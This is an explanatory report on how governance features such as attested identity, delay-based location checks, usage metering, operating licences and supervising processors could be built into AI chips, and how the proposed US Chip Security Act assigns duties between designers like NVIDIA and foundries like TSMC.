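# Enforcing Governance Features in AI Chips Made by Fabless Designers

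## How is an AI chip made, and what would it mean to enforce a feature in it?

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Companies train and run large AI models on many thousands of these chips at once, in data centres, and governments now treat the chips as a way to control AI. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022. Such controls are weakest after the sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way to learn who held a chip once it had left the country.

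Governments and researchers have therefore proposed that the chip itself should carry a function that proves where it is, reports how its owner uses it, or stops it running without permission. For most leading AI chips, one company does the design and another does the manufacturing. NVIDIA, the largest seller, designs its chips in California and owns no chip factory. Its main manufacturer is TSMC, in Taiwan. It is unclear whether anyone can enforce such a feature when the work is divided this way, and whether enforcement would be any easier against a company that does both.

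### From specification to export

An NVIDIA data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) starts as a specification of how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory they can reach, how it will exchange data with neighbouring chips, and which security functions it will carry. Only the designer controls this step. About 31,000 of NVIDIA's 42,000 employees work in research and development, according to its annual report (NVIDIA, 2026).

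Engineers then turn the specification into a circuit, largely with software. *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (Wang, Alrahis and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into three translations. The specification first becomes code in a hardware description language, which describes how the circuit moves and processes data. A second tool converts that code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A third arranges the gates and wires in space to produce the layout, the geometric design file that a factory works from. This last translation is the hardest, especially for the most advanced manufacturing processes.

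Outside firms already contribute at this stage. Designers seldom draw every circuit themselves. They license finished blocks, called "IP" (for intellectual property), and fit them into their own design. The vendor decides what is inside a block, and the designer decides whether to use it and what to connect it to. A designer can even license the root of trust, the small circuit and secret key on which a chip's other security functions depend. The factory also begins to influence the design here, because a netlist has to use gates that one particular factory can make. TSMC's *Business Activities*, a chapter of its 2025 annual report, mentions the process design kits and cell libraries that the company releases so that customers can design for its processes.

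Once the layout is ready, NVIDIA sends it to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. TSMC turns the layout into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. It uses the masks to print the circuit, layer by layer, onto silicon discs called wafers, which it later cuts into separate chips. NVIDIA also names Samsung as a supplier of wafers. A chip is very hard to change after fabrication. Wang and colleagues observe that hardware flaws discovered then usually cannot be patched. Adding a circuit missing from the layout is no easier, and a later firm in the supply chain can at best mount a separate chip beside the original.

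Testing, done partly before packaging and partly after, separates working chips from defective ones. It also matters for governance because companies usually give each chip its own secret key at this stage, a step called key provisioning. Test equipment can write permanent settings into a chip too, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. Whoever runs the test line or writes its instructions therefore decides some of what the finished chip can do.

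Packaging encloses the silicon and connects it to the outside. For an AI chip, this is an advanced manufacturing step in its own right. NVIDIA uses CoWoS, a TSMC service that joins processor chips and stacks of fast memory in a single unit. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Contractors that package and test chips can do part of this work, and NVIDIA has hired two of them, Amkor and SPIL, for its new American production line.

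Electronics manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. NVIDIA lists Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors that assemble and test its final products. These contractors may ship a whole rack, such as one Blackwell system (from NVIDIA's 2024 generation) that connects 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors.

The designer often sells its chips to intermediaries rather than to the company that will run them. NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors. NVIDIA estimates in *Segment Information*, a note to the accounts in the same annual report, that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan traced to end customers in the United States and Europe.

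An exporter may need a licence to ship chips across a border, and the licence can carry conditions. In February 2026 the US government allowed NVIDIA to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China, provided the chips were first inspected in the United States. More commonly, the exporter checks the buyer's name against an official blacklist. CNAS recounts how a smuggler got round this check without relying on any fault in the chips' design or manufacture. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then sent them to China.

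Most of this chain is still in Asia. NVIDIA has begun making chips with TSMC in Arizona and assembling systems in Texas, which brings more of the steps under American jurisdiction. The company was still expanding that production when it published its report.

### Fabless designers, foundries and integrated manufacturers

The argument over enforcement involves three kinds of firm. One is the fabless designer, which designs chips and pays other firms to manufacture them (a "fab" is a chip factory). NVIDIA, for example, describes its approach as a "fabless and contracting manufacturing strategy" that covers fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging.

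A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. According to its *Company Profile*, TSMC has "an exclusive focus on manufacturing its customers' products" and made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. An AI chip is therefore one of thousands of products that TSMC makes.

An integrated manufacturer designs chips and makes them in its own factories, which was once the normal arrangement. *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes a shift over the preceding two decades from a vertical industry, in which one firm did most of the work, to a horizontal one, in which firms pay others to do separate steps because it is cheaper. Intel is the main American company that still uses the integrated model at the leading edge. It makes its products "predominantly" in its own plants, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

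A company can be fabless for one of its chips and integrated for another. Intel's Xeon 6+ server processor and its planned successor, Diamond Rapids, are both integrated products. HotHardware's *Intel Unveils 18A-Built Xeon 6+ Data Center CPUs* reports that Intel makes the Xeon 6+ on its own 18A process. Intel (2026) described Diamond Rapids in August as "built exclusively on Intel technology", and TrendForce's *Intel Unveils Three AI Architectures at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) adds that Intel's foundry division will handle all of the manufacturing and packaging. But Intel is a fabless designer for Gaudi 3, its accelerator for training and running AI models and a direct rival to NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel's *Gaudi 3 AI Accelerator White Paper* (2025) states that TSMC makes the chip on a 5-nanometre process.

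A regulator who wrote rules for "integrated manufacturers" as a class of company would therefore regulate the wrong thing. Which companies count as integrated could also change. Intel has warned that it may stop developing leading-edge processes if it doesn't find a significant outside customer for its next one, 14A. It would then expect to move later products to other foundries, mainly TSMC. Intel is also trying to become a foundry for other companies, but so far it has few external customers, and nearly all of its factory work is for its own products.

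Intel is also an imperfect comparison because its Xeon 6+ and Diamond Rapids are general-purpose processors. They work alongside AI accelerators in a data centre and can run some AI tasks, but they are not the main target of export controls on AI. Intel has TSMC make its dedicated AI accelerator. The integrated model is therefore easy to find in server processors but much harder to find in AI accelerators, the chips that governments most want to govern.

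### What counts as a governance feature

A governance feature is any function of a chip that verifies, reports or limits its location or use for a regulator or treaty partner. Verifying means confirming a fact, such as that a chip is not in a forbidden country. Reporting means sending out information about use, such as how much computation a customer has used. Limiting means refusing or slowing some work, for example by stopping after a licence runs out or by exchanging data at full speed with only a certain number of other chips. Limits take effect even if nobody is watching, while verifying and reporting leave it to people to act on what they learn. CNAS calls these features "hardware-enabled mechanisms". The US Chip Security Act uses the broader term "chip security mechanism", which also includes software, audits and physical checks.

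### Four tests of enforcement

Saying that a government can "enforce" a feature makes several claims at once, and some can be true while others are false. Four tests distinguish these claims.

| Test | Question | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Can a government order some company to include the feature? | The company that controls the necessary step is beyond the government's legal reach |
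| Construction | Can that company build it, with the suppliers and processes open to it? | The feature needs a kind of memory that the foundry does not offer |
| Inspection | Can someone other than the maker check that it is there and works? | The only evidence is the designer's word |
| Persistence | Does it keep working after sale, even if the owner wants it gone? | The owner replaces the firmware, the updatable low-level software on the chip's own controllers, and the feature stops |

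A chip can contain a required feature that doesn't work. Suppose that a government orders a designer to include a location check in every chip it exports. The designer licenses a suitable block and adds it to the layout, and the foundry manufactures it as designed. The block works only after the test contractor loads a key and blows a fuse to switch it on. This step takes extra time on every chip, and some customers dislike the feature, so the designer leaves the step out of the contractor's instructions. The chips ship with the block in place but inactive.

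The duty was real, because the government had a designer within its reach and gave it an order. If the order only required the designer to "include" the feature, the designer might even argue that it had complied. Construction also succeeded, in the sense that the companies were plainly able to make the feature. The result of inspection depends on how the chip is tested. A laboratory that examined the silicon under a microscope would find the block and could easily pass the chip, while an inspector who sent the finished chip a challenge would get no signed reply. Persistence was not at issue, because the feature never worked.

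Making a circuit that is useless until someone loads a key is an established idea in chip security. Rahman and colleagues describe logic locking, in which a designer scatters extra gates through a circuit so that it gives correct results only with the right key. The foundry makes the whole circuit without ever receiving the key. The chips then go to a trusted facility, which writes the key into permanent storage on each one. Logic locking is meant to keep a dishonest foundry from stealing the design, but it also shows that a chip can be completely and correctly fabricated and still lack its function, which a different firm may supply at a different site.

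A feature can also satisfy three of the tests but fail because no law requires it. For example, a designer might build an excellent usage meter because its cloud customers want accurate bills. Outsiders can check the meter, and it lasts for the life of the chip. But the designer could leave it out of the next generation, and a regulator who relied on it would have no power to insist that it stay.

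### The second company

Outsourcing can both help and hinder enforcement. When NVIDIA sends a layout to TSMC, a separate company with its own management and legal exposure receives the complete design before any chips are made. In principle, TSMC could refuse to make chips without the required feature, or could compare the layout with an approved version and report the result to a regulator. When Intel makes a chip it designed itself, no outside manufacturer is in a position to do either.

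The same separation means that the designer may not be able to deliver the feature alone. If the feature is ordinary logic, the foundry has to do almost nothing extra, because it already prints whatever is in the layout. If the feature depends on special key storage, a secure test line or an honest count of the chips produced, the manufacturer or its subcontractors must do more, and a government may not have authority over the company that has to act. Wang and colleagues also list risks of outsourcing, including malicious changes to the circuit at the foundry and overbuilding, in which the foundry makes more chips than the designer ordered. Overbuilt chips would be a particular problem for governance, because they could carry the required circuit and still not appear in any designer's records.

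## Which governance features must be built at the factory?

A designer can put a governance feature into a chip in three ways. It can write firmware, which it can install even years after the sale. It can add ordinary circuits to the layout, which requires a new chip but no new manufacturing technique. Or it can use parts that depend on the manufacturing process, such as one-time fuses or a sensing layer that detects attempts to open the package. The designer can use these parts only if the foundry or packaging firm offers them.

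Five features recur in the proposals: attested identity, location checks, usage metering, operating licences and a separate supervising processor. Some depend on others. A location check is worthless unless the chip can prove its identity, and a licence for a certain amount of computation requires usage metering.

### Attested identity

Attestation is a signed message by which a chip proves its identity and the firmware it is running. The chip signs with a private key that only it should hold, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, already works this way. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), each H100 carries its own private key in fuses, and no other copy survives manufacturing. A verifier sends the GPU a large random number. The GPU puts the number into a report along with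 measurements of its firmware, and signs the report with a temporary key that its permanent key has certified. The verifier then traces the certificates back to NVIDIA, checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.

All this requires dedicated hardware on the chip. The chip needs fuses to hold the key, a root of trust that can use the key without exposing it, and a boot process that rejects any firmware NVIDIA hasn't signed. A firmware update cannot add these to an older chip. It could place a key in rewritable memory, but an owner could then copy the key to another machine, so a signature would prove only that somebody had the key. NVIDIA developed the H100's design over four generations, starting with a firmware check on the V100.

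The H100's protections are meant to let customers who rent computers hide their data from the company that runs them. A regulator would rely on the same circuits for protection against the chip's owner. Designers have generally not built the security of present AI chips to withstand a well-funded owner with physical access to the hardware, as CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* warned in 2024.

Identifying a chip might not always require a key installed at the factory. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead, and re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. If the method worked for hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, a regulator could enrol GPUs already in use. Small tests can't show whether it would, because a larger population is more likely to contain two chips with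 similar fingerprints.

### Delay-based location verification

No signal can travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed using this limit to catch smuggling. A landmark, which is a server at a known site, opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and records how long the answer took.

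Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

D = 200 × T

The landmark measures a round trip, so it halves the time to get T. For a round trip of 8 ms, T is 4 ms and D is 800 km, so the chip is within about 800 km of the landmark. Each additional millisecond on the round trip, including any time the chip spends computing its signature, adds 100 km to D.

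Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than light does in glass, so a limit that no owner could beat would be 1,200 km in this example. This stricter limit makes it harder for honest owners to prove that their chips are in a permitted place. After some trials with real network timings, IAPS guessed that chips fairly close to a landmark would often fail such a test, perhaps more than half the time.

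A fast reply is strong evidence of where a chip is, but a slow one is hardly evidence at all, because the chip may be far away, it may be nearby on a congested network, or its owner may be delaying the reply. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a proposed location protocol, describes commercial and geopolitical reasons why data also takes roundabout routes. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. In the formula above, 356 ms yields a radius of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a round trip of 200 ms or more doesn't rule out any location.

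The test is therefore best seen as a way for owners to show that their chips are not in a restricted country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that if a reply is too slow to rule out a restricted country, the regulator could assume that the chip is there. An inspector could then check in person.

The time limit for a reply depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden territory. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul needs an answer within 6 ms to exclude Qingdao. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so the limit there is 1 ms. Landmarks near such borders must be very close to the chips they check. Overlapping circles from several landmarks can narrow the area, and *BFT-PoLoc* adds a calibration stage that uses machines at known addresses to measure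 how delay relates to distance on the actual network.

If a chip already has attested identity, none of this requires new silicon. IAPS thought a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, reports working prototypes on H100s and quotes NVIDIA as calling the software "technically feasible to develop". NVIDIA now offers its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. Satellite positioning would be much more precise, but it would need a receiver, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the signals often can't get through data centre walls.

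### Usage metering

The H100 already has counters for much of what a regulator might want to know. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) draws on a study by the research organisation RAND to list them. They record arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption, and traffic over NVLink (the connection to other GPUs) and PCIe (the connection to the host processor). Programmers use such counters to find out why their code runs slowly.

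For a chip to report its activity in a trustworthy way, O'Gara and colleagues write, a meter must record the activity, and a protected area of the chip must collect the readings and sign them with a key unique to that chip. The verifier must receive the matching public key before the measurements begin. The H100 has the meters and the key but lacks a protected path from the meters to the key. Its attestation report covers the chip's identity and firmware, while software can reach the counters through ordinary firmware interfaces, which NVIDIA designed for debugging.

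The H100's security features even interfere with metering. Nertney explains that NVIDIA switches off the performance counters in the chip's full confidential mode because their readings could reveal what a customer is computing. A separate developer mode leaves the encryption on but makes the counters available. Neither mode provides the counters a regulator would want, which would keep running, be unreadable to anyone else on the machine, and release only signed totals.

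The total must also be stored in protected memory that keeps its contents without power, or an owner could clear it by restarting the machine. A verifier can learn little about a particular AI model from one chip's total, because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each chip on its own may seem to be doing standard matrix multiplication. The verifier would have to add up signed totals from every chip in a training run, and would need some assurance that the developer hadn't left any chips out.

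NVIDIA could probably build a rough meter in firmware by having the chip's controllers read the existing counters and sign the result. Ansari considers this the cheapest route and the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. A firmware meter might suit a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative cloud companies. A meter for use between rival states would need new circuits, and Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

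### Operating licences

An operating licence is a temporary permission that a chip needs to keep running. When the licence expires, the chip stops by itself, even if its owner has disconnected it from the internet and shielded it from radio. An "off" signal would be simpler, but it could not reach such a chip.

In January 2024 CNAS proposed a security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where required, a valid licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide such a system into the licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip. In their version, each licence names one chip, so an owner can't use it on another, and carries a serial number, so the same chip can't accept it twice.

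Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, has since worked out a circuit in more detail. It scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, and each block follows the same routine:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
2. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to a stored allowance.
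4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts some small but essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power, so the owner gains nothing by restarting the chip, and the block does not need permanent memory.

A compact signature checker takes about 9,000 logic gates, or fewer than 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand such blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari finds the budget for each block tight once designers add protective circuitry, but blocks several times larger would still take up only a few per cent of the chip.

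Petrie's main design needs nothing special from the foundry. The blocks use standard circuit components, and they contain no secret, because checking a signature takes only the issuer's public key. The designer draws that key into the layout as a fixed pattern. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into fuses after manufacture, when somebody could write the wrong one by accident or on purpose. With a hardwired key, no test contractor could leave the feature inactive by skipping a step. But every chip made from the same masks would accept signatures from the same issuer, and replacing the issuer's key would require new masks.

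Some of Petrie's alternative blocks do use one-time memory. One avoids random numbers by permanently recording each licence it has accepted. A new licence every day for five years would use up about 2,000 bits.

Existing chips could gain a weaker licence through firmware. CNAS suggested this in 2024 as an early measure for exports to places with a high risk of smuggling, and Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would stop a chip unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically authorised it. Chips with secure boot accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so outsiders can't install such a licence without the manufacturer's help. Intel On Demand already sells customers licences that unlock functions on chips they own. A licence could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. Under a RAND proposal that Ansari summarises, a GPU would drop to 1% of its normal performance when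 its licence expired.

### A separate supervising processor

The most ambitious proposal, flexHEG (short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), gives these jobs to a second processor that monitors the AI chip. The concept came from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In July, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) sketched a version in which instructions would have to pass through a compliance processor before the AI chip could run them. The compliance processor would also have a tamper-protected clock and firmware that several parties could renew jointly. The following month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

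A later version of the proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), makes automatic enforcement optional. According to Ansari, the team came to regard the originally planned, fully automatic compliance checks on the device as "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see them as a violation of their sovereignty.

In the 2025 design, a "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, check whether a claim is true, and sign a certificate that reveals nothing else. For example, it could certify that a developer trained a model with less than a stated amount of computation. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. If sensors detect tampering, the system erases its secret keys, and its designers could also have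 it destroy the AI chip. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only from parties authorized to set them, such as the chip's owner or a group of states. It could also require a firmware update every three months or so and block the AI chip if none arrived.

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to build the guarantee processor. Putting it on the AI chip gives the best security and the best access to data, but takes years and requires the designer's full cooperation. A company could instead add it to finished machines, for instance by replacing the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already fits its own network cards to NVIDIA's rack systems, which suggests that NVIDIA would not have to make this part. A third option is to write new firmware for controllers already on the GPU. NVIDIA's chips reportedly have between 10 and 40 of these controllers. The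 quickest option is software on the host processor, which can produce evidence of what a developer ran but can't stop the developer from running something else.

Where the guarantee processor sits affects how much work it has to do. To control who can read the data leaving an AI chip, it has to encrypt that data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, as a share of an H100's own computing power, encrypting the outgoing PCIe traffic would take about 0.5%, the NVLink traffic about 3%, and all traffic to and from the chip's memory about 11%. A processor at the edge of the server therefore has much less work to do than one beside the memory, but it gives a less direct view of the computation. Ansari regards the effect on performance as an open engineering question.

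The enclosure is different because firmware and logic circuits can't provide it. One design surrounds the chip with a fine conductive mesh and constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if anyone cuts it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. Small security processors already use such enclosures, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest US government rating. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce more heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure or through coolant pipes that cross it.

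A mechanism that destroys the AI chip after tampering might also have to be built at the factory. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading thousands or millions of antifuses across the chip. An antifuse is a tiny link that starts out open and closes permanently under high voltage. The chip would work only while the right antifuses stayed open, and they would have to be built in when the chip is made. Capacitors on the circuit board could instead damage the chip with an electrical surge, which would require no change to the silicon.

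Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that it would take one to four years to add an integrated version to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so even if every designer had started that month, the integrated version would not take over before about the end of 2028. Only retrofits, firmware and software could therefore meet their goal of large-scale deployment by 2027.

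Some researchers want to avoid relying on a trusted processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from Oxford, proposes a system that taps the cables connecting a cluster of AI chips to the outside world and records a digital fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor can later demand the original data and have a separate facility check it. The system would need inspectors on site and new equipment around the cluster, but no change to the chips.

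### What only a manufacturing process can supply

Far fewer governance features depend on the foundry than the phrase "built into the chip" suggests. A fabless designer can decide on its own to add counters, encryption engines, licence checks with a hardwired key and the guarantee processor, because all of these are ordinary logic, though it needs time for a new design.

One-time fuses depend on the manufacturing process, but the H100 already has them, so a fabless designer has met this requirement at least once on an advanced chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a possible substitute, the physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from tiny variations in a chip's components, such as its memory cells. The chip would not need to store its key in fuses, but someone would still have to record the matching public key before the chip was sold.

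The largest gap is the tamper-sensing enclosure, which nobody yet sells for a leading AI chip. It would be added during packaging and assembly rather than when the wafer is made. A government that wanted only location checks on cooperative exporters wouldn't need the enclosure, but a treaty between rivals probably would, unless inspectors compensated for its absence.

CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could close the technical gaps with 18 months to four years of serious work. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering work but no fundamental research), requires R&D (plausible, but without working prototypes) and speculative. It rates none of the five features as currently deployable for governance use. Ansari worked from published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed,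 so the ratings may lag behind practice, especially for location software. The taxonomy has no separate entry for plain attested identity, so the rating below is for remote attestation, a category that includes some forms of licensing.

| Feature | Silicon needed | Firm in control | Readiness, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested identity | Root of trust, signing circuit and one-time fuses for the key | Designer, with whoever writes the keys | Near-term on existing commercial hardware; requires R&D to resist determined adversaries |
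| Delay-based location verification | None beyond attested identity | Designer for the firmware; landmark operator for the timing | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Usage metering | Counters (present in the H100), a protected path to the signing key, and memory that survives a loss of power | Designer | Requires R&D |
| Operating licences | For a firmware version, existing secure boot; for a hardware version, a random number generator, signature checker and allowance counter | Designer for the mechanism; licence issuer for renewals | Requires R&D |
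| Supervising processor (flexHEG) | Guarantee processor, encryption engine and tamper-sensing enclosure; antifuses are optional | Designer and packaging firm if integrated; network-card or server maker if retrofitted | Requires R&D |

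## Whom does the law require to include the feature?

Of the five features, the location check is the closest to becoming a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China and other restricted countries. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it in the House in May 2025. The fullest recent version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), dated 28 June 2026, which Huizenga offered as an addition to the annual defence bill. Under this text, a foundry such as TSMC would have no duty to secure the chips it makes for other companies, but it is much less clear who would have that duty.

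### A duty attached to the chip

The June 2026 text gives the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, one year to write a rule. The rule must require a "chip security mechanism" to protect a covered chip whenever anyone exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user or use within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce adds.

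The requirement doesn't cover chips inside the United States. It applies when a chip is moved abroad, which may happen months after tape-out and after several changes of owner, and a designer can't know at the design stage which chips will leave the country. This timing suits a mechanism that can be applied to a finished chip, such as firmware or an inspection, much better than it suits a new circuit.

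The bill's central requirement does not name the companies that must comply. Commerce must ask the public for comments on guidance to clarify "the categories of persons subject to this requirement", so Congress would leave much of the choice to the officials who write the rule. The cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) assumes that the duty would fall on exporters. However, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, described the requirement as falling on "advanced chip manufacturers", a phrase that would ordinarily include TSMC.

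The budget office's reading fits the text better, since a company that never ships a chip abroad can hardly break a rule about exports. But the exporter may be unable to build the feature. A distributor in Singapore, for example, can't sign firmware for an H100. If Commerce required location checks, the distributor could comply only by using software that NVIDIA had written or approved. Even if Commerce never ordered NVIDIA to supply that software, NVIDIA would have a strong commercial reason to do so, because its customers could not otherwise ship the chips legally.

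### Covered chips and permitted mechanisms

The definition of a covered chip starts with the categories that the United States already uses to control advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items" and excludes products that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, chips that mainly route network traffic, and central processing units (CPUs) that are not "graphics processing units or similar products".

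This last exclusion matters for the comparison with integrated manufacturers because it excludes Intel's Xeon 6+ and Diamond Rapids. The Intel chip the bill is most likely to cover is Gaudi 3, which TSMC makes.

The bill names three kinds of mechanism and leaves room for others:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the exporter said the chips would go
- regular declarations that every chip is accounted for, from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable
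- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill calls the declarations "attestations", but they are statements by a company and are unrelated to the signed messages that a chip produces. An American company that relies on the declarations must certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of its chips, including during repair and disposal.

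Of the three named methods, only the location check involves the chip itself. Commerce may also choose different methods for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept declarations from an American cloud company with its own data centre in Japan but require location checks from a reseller in Malaysia. If Congress passed the bill, Commerce could enforce it fully using only audits and declarations, without any chip gaining a governance feature.

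The first rule is also limited to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. The bill does not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that "requires physical changes to hardware", or a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). An operating licence would presumably count as such a mechanism. A location check on a chip that already has attested identity meets all these conditions, because it needs only software and firmware.

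### Deadlines, waiver and penalties

Commerce would have to start assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment. Within 210 days of enactment it would have to send Congress a report, within 270 days propose a rule, and within a year issue the final rule. Officials would therefore have 60 days to turn the report into a draft rule and another 95 to collect comments and revise it. The requirement applies only so far as it is consistent with the report's recommendations, so cautious recommendations would produce a weak rule.

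Commerce could require more later. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three years, it would have to assess possible enhancements, including ways to prevent tampering, and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. If Commerce found an enhancement appropriate, it would have two years after the assessment to require it. On the calendar above, the first enhanced requirement could come as late as January 2031. That would give designers enough time to change their silicon if integrating a guarantee processor takes one to four years, as Petrie and Aarne estimate.

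Commerce could waive any of these requirements, though the bill makes this difficult. After consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, it would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export-control powers had not dealt with the problem of foreign chips outside the rule. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

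Breaking the rule would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on exports of this kind. The Act allows civil fines of up to $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An illegal shipment of chips worth $50 million could therefore bring a civil fine of up to $100 million. Wilful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

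These penalties are heavy, but the Congressional Budget Office expected very few additional people to face them. It estimated that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. These employees would finish the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write the reports. Their listed tasks don't include inspecting foreign data centres, so companies would presumably do most audits.

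### The foundry exemption

The bill's main provisions end with several rules of construction, which guide how officials and courts read the rest. Under the rule on foundries, nothing in the bill directs Commerce to apply the chip security requirements to a company that fabricates covered chips, "unless the person also designs the respective covered integrated circuit products".

The word "respective" requires Commerce to determine who designed each chip, so a company can be exempt for one product but not for another. The drafters thereby avoided the mistake of regulating "integrated manufacturers" as a class of company.

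| Chip | Designer | Fabricator | Is the fabricator exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU | NVIDIA | TSMC | Yes |
| AI accelerator that Intel designs and makes | Intel | Intel | No |
| Another company's AI accelerator, made by Intel | The customer | Intel | Yes |
| Cloud company's custom AI chip | The cloud company and a design partner | A foundry | Yes, unless the foundry also took part in the design |

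NVIDIA can't use the exemption because it doesn't fabricate chips, but this alone does not give it a duty, since the exemption only releases companies from one. NVIDIA would have its own duty if it exported the chips itself or if Commerce's rule named designers.

If Intel made an accelerator of its own design in its own factory, it would be in much the same position as NVIDIA. It would lose the exemption because it designed the chip, and owning the factory would add no further obligations. If Intel spun off its factories, the new foundry would be exempt, but the company that kept the designs would still be covered. The case is largely hypothetical for now, because Intel's integrated products are CPUs. When Intel makes an accelerator for a customer, it is exempt for that chip, even if the same factory is also making a covered Intel design.

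The bill is harder to apply to custom chips because it doesn't define "designs". Cloud companies often develop these chips with a specialist, as Google has done with Broadcom for its TPU accelerators. One company might write the specification while the other turns it into a layout and orders the wafers, so both could reasonably be called the designer. If the cloud company ships the chips to its own data centre abroad, it is also the exporter and, if it is American, could ask Commerce to accept declarations. The specialist, which may know the chip's security circuits best, might have no duty beyond answering Commerce's questions.

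The lack of a definition of "designs" could also matter to foundries. TSMC supplies the cell libraries its customers build their circuits from. If supplying these counted as designing the chip, hardly any foundry would be exempt and the exemption would be pointless, so "designs" must mean something more. A manufacturer that also turned a customer's specification into a finished layout would have a much weaker claim to the exemption.

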